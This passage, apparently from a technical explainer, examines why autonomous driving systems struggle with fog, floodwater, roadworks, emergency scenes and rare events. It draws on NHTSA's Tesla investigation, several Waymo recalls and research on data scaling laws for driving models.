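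But disagreement between sensors is also useful, because it shows that one of them is wrong. Suppose that a camera misses a stopped car in one foggy encounter in 100, and that radar does the same (both figures are invented). If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the car only once in 10,000 encounters. Real failures are never fully independent, and software that accepts a detection from either sensor also accepts the false alarms of both. Eight cameras in the same fog share the same weakness, so their agreement is poor evidence that the road is clear.

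Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Ordinary image processing discards some of what a sensor measures, so a model that works from the raw readings might recover detail in very bright or dark areas. It couldn't recover detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum reading, and it wouldn't remove fog, which Tesla's claim didn't cover.

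When visibility is 100 metres, a camera still keeps about a third of the contrast at 30 metres. "Essentially blind", as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes Tesla's cars in glare, fog or dust, is therefore too strong as a general description. A car can still drive safely with that much contrast if it detects the loss and slows down or alerts the driver. Regulators are examining whether Tesla's cars do that.

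### The investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. Investigators are also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

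NHTSA suspects a defect in Tesla's degradation detection system, which should recognise when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

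At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to respond to an alert. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres, the system has to alert the driver when it detects the fog, because by the time the cameras detect an obstacle, the driver can't respond before the car reaches it.

According to NHTSA, Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

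On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only design. The letter doesn't reproduce the document's contents, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's engineers were describing a general need for radar or a few cases in which it helped.

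Several of NHTSA's questions to Tesla concern false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers may learn to ignore a chime that sounds at every patch of glare, but they may also overlook a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and requested any tests of how it affects drivers. It has also asked how Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility affected the number of real hazards the software missed.

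NHTSA is comparing these limits with Tesla's public claims. It has asked Tesla to justify statements including a company post claiming that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions" and Musk's reply to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA defines reduced visibility as airborne particles or light sources that the vehicle cannot clear. It doesn't automatically count general rain or darkness, because wipers and headlights may deal with them.

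The investigation was still open in the autumn of 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false alarms. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the case as an engineering analysis. Such an analysis can be the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, but NHTSA has not announced a finding that the cars are defective.

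Nine crashes among three million vehicles aren't enough to calculate a crash rate either. That would require the distance FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare, and a comparable figure for cars with radar. The evidence so far is stronger against Tesla's warning system than against cameras themselves. But it still weakens Tesla's case for using only cameras, because a car with one type of sensor depends heavily on detecting when that sensor has stopped working.

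### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo's flood recall involved a car with all three types of sensor. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to local reporting cited by WDBO.

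Waymo restricted its fleet the same day. On 24 April, its Safety Board reviewed the case and decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. On faster roads, these cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they had flagged as possibly impassable. According to the filing, 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because the fault was in how the driving system behaved and every car had the same system.

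This was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction, because no camera had failed and the system had detected the water. Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertain objects because it gives the sensors time to get a better view. It works badly for deep water because getting closer doesn't reveal the depth, and the car may lose control before the software gets any new information.

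The word "potentially" in Waymo's account matters because detecting water is easier than judging its depth or current. Calm water reflects the sky into a camera and can reflect a lidar pulse away from the car, so neither sensor reliably detects the road underneath. Software can estimate depth from indirect signs, such as how far the water reaches up a kerb or another car's wheels, or from a map of the ground's height. Current is harder still to judge, and the US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars. Waymo left the cause section of the filing blank, so it isn't clear whether the software underestimated the depth or judged it correctly and underestimated the danger.

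A rule to stop for all standing water would have saved this car but made the service almost unusable in the rain. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stretches of standing water in a year and ten are too deep to cross. Stopping at every one would prevent ten flooded cars but cause 9,990 needless stops, some of them in fast traffic where the driver behind may not react in time. A detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of both the shallow and the deep stretches would cut the needless stops to about 500, but a car would drive into deep water about once every two years. These figures are invented, but the same trade-off applies to any real detector, and the right balance depends on how much worse a flooded car is than a needless stop.

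Waymo's first remedy was to limit where and when its cars may drive, which avoided the judgement altogether. According to the filing, Waymo tightened its weather-related controls and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. Electrek (2026) likened the recall to a smartphone update, a comparison that leaves out these limits. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing it.

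Such restrictions can use information that no sensor on the car provides. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on the day of the incident, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and a company can park its fleet or keep its cars off certain roads when a warning arrives. Doing so interrupts service, and it only helps if the warning arrives before the flooding. Gauges and storm reports that day confirmed that water rose rapidly in low-lying areas, so a road that was safe when a trip began could have been under water before the car got there.

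## Why are roadworks, emergency scenes and human behaviour hard for driving systems?

A driving system can detect every object in a scene and still misread the scene. In San Antonio, the car's sensors could not reliably measure the depth of the water. Roadworks pose a different problem. Crews put out cones, signs and flashing lights so that drivers will notice them, but the system also has to work out what these objects mean together, for instance that a lane that looks open is closed.

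Roadworks and emergency scenes are hard for driving systems because the same object can mean different things in different situations. One orange cone in the gutter has probably fallen off a lorry, but thirty in a row mark a closed lane. A police car with its lights on may be hurrying to a crash or holding back the traffic behind it. Software could label every cone and police car correctly and still misjudge both situations.

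### A lane that is mapped, painted and closed

Many driverless cars carry a detailed map of the lanes and compare it with what their sensors detect. At roadworks, the map may still show a closed lane as open, and the painted lines still mark it. Only the temporary signs and cones show that it is closed. Software that followed the majority of this evidence would drive into the closed lane, even though the map adds little evidence beyond the painted lines, because mapmakers used those lines to map the lane.

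Cones also leave wide gaps between them. The US federal manual on traffic control devices recommends a maximum spacing along a closed lane, in feet, of twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 55 mph road that allows 110 feet (34 metres), or about seven car lengths. Human drivers treat the row as a continuous barrier, but planning software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find plenty of room to drive between them. The software therefore has to join the cones into a boundary, and at 55 mph the car travels from one to the next in about 1.4 seconds. If the car ends up on the wrong side, the software can mistake the same cones for the edge of an open lane.

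Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo in May, described signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up", in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

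Waymo told NHTSA that in the May entries the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway dangers "and/or" had failed to recognise the roadworks. The second fault calls for better perception, but a car that recognises the zone and ranks it below another danger needs different priorities. For example, if a lorry drifts towards the car, an empty lane beyond the cones looks like a good escape route unless the software accounts for people who may be on foot there. Waymo's "and/or" does not make clear how many of the seven cars had each fault.

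Twelve of the 13 entries fell on two days. Human drivers may read the same closure differently, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake, so the 13 entries may stem from only a few confusing closures.

Waymo's remedy addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and allow more remote assistance if a car enters one. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. Public freeway rides followed in late July, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

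Despite the remedy, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, with a software remedy still to come.

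Waymo said that the November recall stemmed from "unusual circumstances", and that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The 11 new incidents may not have had the same cause as those in May, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. But the DMV pointed out that the incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. Evidently, the fix didn't work for closed lanes in general, which is what regulators needed.

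### The Xiaomi crash

The driver is supposed to catch such a mistake when using a driver-assistance system. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students. The details that follow come from a timeline Xiaomi published, based on the car's records.

The car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour at night with its motorway assistance on. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier at roughly 97 kilometres an hour, between two and four seconds after the warning.

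In that time it would have covered between 60 and 120 metres. A driver who took one second to react and then braked hard on dry asphalt would have needed about 106 metres to stop from the original speed. Depending on the true distance, even a quick and correct response might have come too late.

The warning was about an obstacle, not roadworks. Crews normally place signs well before a closure, and a system that recognised them could have alerted the driver while the barrier was still far away. The driver also couldn't rely on automatic emergency braking, which Xiaomi said did not respond to cones or water-filled barriers on this model.

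### When a person overrides the rules

Police in California sometimes clear a stretch of freeway with a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so nobody can pass. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass the patrol cars during a traffic break. Rivers reported that it went briefly onto the shoulder, and officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

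A traffic break described only as objects and speeds is a slow vehicle with free space beside it, which is ordinarily a reason to overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California. Hogan had never learned the manoeuvre but stayed behind the patrol cars, knowing that police officers who swerve in front of traffic with their lights on want something from the drivers behind.

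Hand signals are also difficult because an instruction remains in force after the gesture ends. A working traffic light stays red for as long as drivers must wait, but an officer may raise a hand for two seconds and then turn to face the other road.

Waymo's second November recall followed a crash in which a car recognised an officer's signal to stop but did not keep obeying it once it could no longer detect the officer. On 8 May 2026, the car stopped at a junction as the officer had signalled. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that, according to the filing, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, six months after the crash.

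A car that remembers every "stop" until the same person signals "go" could be left waiting, because the officer might hand over to a colleague or leave. The software must also decide whose signals count. A person waving at the roadside could be a traffic controller, someone hailing a taxi or a prankster. Obeying everyone would let anyone stop the car, but requiring a police uniform would make it ignore a firefighter or a passer-by warning of a crash round the bend.

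A stopped school bus also changes the rules. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must generally wait until it has finished. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

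Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. The filing dates the faulty software to releases from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. The repair may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

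As with the officer's hand, the hard part is following a sequence. NHTSA's questions to Waymo covered passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so, or is finishing, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. A single camera image of a stationary yellow bus may not show which of these applies, or whether the bus is just parked.

### People who haven't decided yet

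Whether a lane is closed is already settled when the car arrives, but a pedestrian standing at a kerb may not yet have decided whether to cross. Even a perfect description of the scene therefore leaves several outcomes possible.

A cyclist riding towards a parked van may brake behind it or pull out into the self-driving car's lane to pass it. A model that can output only one path, and is trained to minimise its average error, will tend to predict a path between the two. That path would clip the corner of the van, which the cyclist will try hard to avoid.

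Developers therefore have their models predict several possible paths for each road user and assign each path a probability. In the prediction task for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, a model receives about one second of movement and may propose up to six paths per road user for the next eight seconds. If five road users each have three plausible paths, there are 243 (3⁵) possible combinations. Road users also affect one another's choices, so if one of two friends steps off the kerb, the other probably will too.

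A car sometimes has to plan for an outcome other than the most likely one. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the cyclist will wait behind the van, a car that plans only for that outcome has no reason to slow down, but a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone is far too high. Slowing down takes a few seconds and gives the cyclist time to commit to a path, so caution provides new information here, unlike in the floodwater example. But a car that slowed for every remote possibility would take too long to get through town and frustrate the drivers behind it.

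People's behaviour also depends on what the car does. On a busy road, a driver in the next lane may leave a gap only after the car has signalled and begun to edge across. If the software predicts other drivers' movements without accounting for its own car's effect on them, it may never find a gap. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) showed that a robot in a dense crowd can classify every route as unsafe and stop, even if it predicts each person's path well. They called this extreme case the "freezing robot problem". Their solution was to model the robot and the people together, assuming that they make room for one another.

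That assumption is also risky, because somebody looking at a phone may not make room. Recorded driving only helps a little in judging how far to rely on the assumption. If the recording car braked for a cyclist, the log shows what the cyclist did next, but not what would have happened if the car had kept going.

Some of the people a driving system must avoid are hidden from view. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened inquiries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also cited a model in which an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

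The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver passing parked cars outside a school might have slowed down before any child was visible. With half a second to react and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 from 10 mph. Waymo's figures are good evidence of how fast the car reacted, but they don't show whether it should already have been driving more slowly in case a child was there.

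### Are emergency scenes edge cases?

NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to detect and respond properly to such situations a functional insufficiency.

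NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* instead reported a demand for solutions by the end of July. NHTSA told developers to focus on the problem immediately, but it set no date for a finished fix.

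A fleet encounters rare events far more often than any one driver does. The table shows the difference for an event that happens once every million miles. The figure for all US traffic assumes about 3.3 trillion miles a year.

| Who is counting | Distance driven | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| One driver | 12,000 miles a year | Once in about 80 years |
| One car in a fleet of 3,900 | About 1,000 miles a week | Once in about 19 years |
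| The whole fleet | 4 million miles a week | Four times a week |
| All US traffic | 3.3 trillion miles a year | About 9,000 times a day |

The fleet's operator would have about 200 cases a year to study, and can't reasonably call the event unforeseeable after the first few weeks.

Emergency scenes are surely more common than that. If an ordinary driver passes one a year, the same fleet passes about 330 a week. Even if it handled 99 per cent of them correctly, it would still fail at about three a week, and any of those failures could delay an ambulance. These scenes are routine for firefighters, so they see a car that can't handle one as failing at an ordinary task.

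Whether an emergency scene counts as an edge case depends on the definition, however, and not just on how often it happens. Koopman defines edge cases by what the training data lacks, so even a common emergency scene could be one. Morrison used the term in its everyday sense of something rare. Under either definition, calling a scene an edge case doesn't excuse the system's failure to handle it, and Morrison's term "functional insufficiency" places the responsibility on the system's design.

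The problem was also well known when he wrote. According to a California State Assembly paper, robotaxis from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, blocked emergency responders in August 2023, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power at the time was to suspend or revoke a company's permit, so it negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Rules the department adopted in April 2026 let it impose narrower limits, such as banning a company's vehicles from freeways.

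NHTSA's letter named no company, but Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi fleet and has changed its software in several of the areas the agency raised. Its June remedy for construction zones also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles there, and all the affected cars had received it before NHTSA sent the letter. Waymo began the hand-signal update in mid-September and finished it on the day of the San Francisco traffic break, though the traffic break required a different skill.

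Waymo told Reuters in November that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's complaint, because crash figures don't include cases where a robotaxi delays a fire engine without hitting it.

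Part of the solution may be to send information about emergencies directly to the cars. Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from California, has proposed national standards that would require operators to communicate better with first responders and local officials during emergencies. The California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the November traffic break, so a direct line might have helped. But the first officer to reach a crash has more urgent work than contacting every robotaxi company, and until someone does, the driving systems must interpret the scene without that help.

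## Why does more data help so little with rare cases?

More data improves driving models on average, but each further improvement tends to require more miles than the last. Although a large fleet encounters many rare situations every week, most of the extra recordings show ordinary driving.

More data helps so little partly because rare cases don't come up often. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that ordinary scenes also interfere with learning the rare ones. They work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

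### How ordinary scenes interfere with rare ones

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each example or small batch. If a scene has only one right response, every recording of it pushes the parameters in the same direction. But many scenes have several right responses. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry may safely overtake or wait, and each recording shows only one of these choices. Even when a model correctly rates the two as equally likely, recordings of overtaking and recordings of waiting still push its parameters in opposite directions.

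Suppose a rare case makes up a share *p* of the examples, and training runs for *T* steps. The case appears about *pT* times and its pushes add up, so the signal grows in proportion to *pT*. The pushes from ambiguous common scenes mostly cancel out, but what remains grows as √*T*, just as 10,000 coin tosses typically leave a gap of around 100 between heads and tails. These pushes point in random directions, so if *d* numbers describe each scene, only about 1/√*d* of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case. The noise therefore grows as √(*T*/*d*).

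Dividing the signal by the noise gives *p*√(*Td*). The model learns the case reliably only when this ratio reaches about one, so *T* must be at least about 1/(*dp*²). Because *p* is squared, a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. With *d* = 1,000, a case that makes up one example in a million needs about a billion examples, in which it appears about 1,000 times. A case that makes up one in ten million needs about 100 billion examples, in which it appears about 10,000 times.

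Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get from one case to the model's total error by assuming that the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the case ranked *i* has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^β. A smaller β means a heavier tail. If the model has learned the cases down to rank *i* after *T* steps, its error ε is the combined probability of all rarer cases. For β above 1, ε is proportional to *i*^(1 − β), so the rarest case the model has learned has a frequency proportional to ε^(β/(β − 1)). Substituting this for *p* in 1/(*dp*²) shows that *T* must grow as 1/(*d*ε^(2β/(β − 1))), so the error falls as *T*^(−(β − 1)/(2β)).

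For β = 2 the power is −1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For β = 1.25 it is −0.1, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much.

Much of this slow progress comes from the heavy tail itself and would remain even if ordinary scenes caused no interference. If a model could learn each case from a single appearance, *T* would only have to grow as 1/*p*, and the error would fall as *T* to the power −(β − 1)/β. Halving the error would take 4 times as much data for β = 2 and 32 times as much for β = 1.25.

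### A small network in an artificial world

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on synthetic data. Nine in ten examples are of a single common type, whose correct label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The rest are rare examples, each with one fixed label, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. They report no experiment in which they trained such a network and measured its error.

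Their construction also allows the rare labels to be arbitrary, so learning one rare example needn't help with any other. Real rare cases have more in common. A model that has learned to avoid a mattress on the road has probably learned something useful about avoiding a sofa. To the extent that learning one case helps with others, the derivation overstates how much data a driving model needs.

The derivation also lets the noise accumulate over all *T* steps, though much of it should die away as the network approaches the ideal that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe. In that ideal network, the hidden units for rare examples switch off when a common example appears, and training doesn't adjust a unit's incoming connections in response to examples that leave it switched off. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, but they don't prove it.

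Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument, since *Diagnosing the Long Tail* promotes Meteor, the company's tool for finding and fixing rare failures, as an alternative to waiting for those failures to recur. But the basic concern isn't unique to Mobileye. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) had already traced the safety problem to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous number of ways driving scenes can differ.

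### The exponent is not Chinchilla's

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their result with evidence from language models. They attribute exponents below 0.1 to "the Chinchilla law", and calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting an error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take 10²⁰ times as much data. Their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), estimates that cutting the error rate to 1 in a million would take 10⁴⁰ times as many parameters and as much data. The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent comes from a study other than Chinchilla.

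*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which describes DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, fits a formula to the loss of more than 400 trained models. Loss is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. In the formula, loss is the sum of a floor of 1.69, a term proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.34, and a term proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.28. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a similar fit with both exponents at about −0.35.

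*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) also found exponents below 0.1, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. These aren't directly comparable with the exponents in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla fit, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves that head towards zero, with no floor. In the Kaplan fit, doubling the data cuts the whole loss by about 6 per cent. In the Chinchilla fit, it cuts the data term by about 18 per cent and leaves the floor unchanged. With Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28, cutting that term a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data, which is still impractical but far less than the 10²⁰ times needed with an exponent of 0.1.

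If anything, correcting the exponent makes the derivation look better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as a moderate tail like that of natural language, and this value gives a predicted exponent of 0.25, close to Chinchilla's 0.28. They get 0.1 only by assuming a heavier tail, and they report no measurement of β for driving.

One close match is weak support, because other theories can also account for the exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts them from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much extra context narrows down the next word. These predictions have no adjustable parameters, and they closely matched the results of training models on two collections of text.

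The larger problem is that a language model's loss isn't a failure rate. Several words could reasonably come next at most points in a sentence, so some loss remains however much data the model sees. Similarly, a driving model can't be sure whether a human would overtake a slow lorry or wait, which raises its loss even though the car is safe either way. The failure rate could therefore fall faster or more slowly than the loss, and only tests of driving models can show which.

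### What happens when driving models get more data

Three studies have measured this directly. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used data from Nvidia. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used data from Waymo and increased model size along with the amount of data.

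| Study | Most driving data used | Open-loop result | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Over 30,000 hours | Error falls as data to the power −0.188 | No power law; safety gains slow down |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Error falls as data to the power −0.4, above a floor | No improvement after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Loss falls with computing power, above a floor | Failures fall with computing power |

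Naumann and colleagues' main measure of error was the distance between where the model predicted the car would be in three seconds and where the human driver took it. They estimated that reducing this error by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours of driving on top of the 8,192 they already had. A 3 per cent reduction would take about 29,000 more hours, and 5 per cent about 273,000.

These data requirements are so large because the fitted curve levels off at a floor only 6 to 7 per cent below the error the model had already reached, so more data could not reduce that model's error any further. A larger model matched the 8,192-hour result with only about 3,000 hours, so the floor partly reflected the model's size. A small exponent can't explain the requirements, since 0.4 is four times Mobileye's 0.1.

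In closed-loop tests, more data stopped helping much sooner. Naumann and colleagues ran their models on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic and measured how far the models drove before leaving the road. The distance levelled off at about one kilometre. One likely reason is that human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so more hours of recordings add few examples of how to get back there. Once the model drifts, it is in a position that is rare in its training data, and its next mistake may be larger.

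In Waymo's simulator, by contrast, failures kept falling as Baniodeh and colleagues trained larger models on more data. They suggest that earlier researchers saw little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because those researchers compared models with different designs. That doesn't explain the results from Nvidia and Li Auto, because researchers there also kept one design while adding data. Other differences may matter more. Waymo's models received the positions of road users instead of raw camera images, and Baniodeh and colleagues had more than 50 times as much driving data as Naumann and colleagues.

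The Waymo result is the best evidence that scale improves driving, not just prediction, but it is weak evidence about rare cases. A simulated run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall because the cars hesitated less, even if they caused just as many collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their experiments covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures.

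Baniodeh and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of computing power, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needs more data for its size. They suspect this is partly because most of the recordings show uneventful driving, such as going straight. They didn't test that explanation, but it is consistent with Mobileye's view that the model learns little from most examples.

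*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives further reason not to rely on open-loop scores. Researchers gave a driving model called AutoVLA extra training in two ways and tested it in simulation. Open-loop training raised its pedestrian collision rate from about 36 per cent to 75 per cent, while closed-loop training lowered it to 12 per cent. The scenarios were difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving, but they show that extra training can make a model considerably more dangerous.

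Zheng and colleagues got their most useful result for rare cases by changing the mix of data. They chose two side-road manoeuvres that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of them while keeping the total amount of data the same. The model's error on these manoeuvres fell by 9.7 to 16.9 per cent, and by 22.8 to 32.9 per cent with four times as many examples.

Under the study's power law, doubling the dataset by adding two million demonstrations would cut the average error by about 12 per cent. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples improved these manoeuvres by about as much. However, these were open-loop results, and a company can add examples only of situations it already knows are a problem.

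### Fixing failures one at a time

Developers often find problems by driving a car, recording its failures, fixing each one and driving again. Koopman's two imaginary worlds have the same rate of unsafe surprises, but one has more kinds of surprise than the other. Comparing them also shows when this process stops working. The table applies the idea to two systems, using smaller numbers that are also invented.

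| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of failure | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Overall failure rate | Once per million miles | Once per million miles |
| Failures in 100 million test miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types that appear in those miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Failure rate after fixing them | Close to zero | Once per 1.01 million miles |

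After 100 million miles, each of A's failure types has occurred about ten times, so the engineers can fix them all. Each of B's types has had only about a 1 per cent chance of occurring, so the engineers can find and fix about 100 of them, leaving about 9,900. This lowers B's failure rate by about 1 per cent. Finding half of B's types would take nearly seven billion miles.

The engineers could tell which system they had by checking how often failures repeat. A's 100 failures would come from the same ten problems, while nearly all of B's would be new. A company that keeps finding new failures therefore probably has many more to find, even if it has fixed every failure so far.

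A real system probably has both kinds of failure. Suppose one has all of A's failure types and all of B's, so it fails twice per million miles. After 100 million miles of testing and fixing, it fails about once per million. Another 100 million miles of the same work lowers that rate by only about 1 per cent. Koopman calls this limit a ceiling. Anyone who extrapolated from the first round of fixes would badly underestimate the work remaining.

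This argument depends on what counts as one type of failure. The example assumes that each fix removes exactly one type, but teaching a car to slow down whenever its view is poor might remove hundreds. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that developers can generalise from the failures they have seen to broader classes and that this will help, but he doubts that it will be enough. He argues that a vehicle must also be able to tell when it has met something new. In conference slides, Koopman (2026) still called it impracticable to train on enough edge cases.

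Waymo's closed-lane incidents may include both kinds. The first 13 could come from a few repeated problems, like A's, but the incidents after the June remedy suggest that "driving into a closed lane" may be many different failures that look alike. Fixes can also introduce new failures, as Waymo's 2025 update may have done with school buses.

### A rare failure that happens every time

Training normally minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives a rare situation very little weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. A system might fail in this situation every time and still have a very low average loss.

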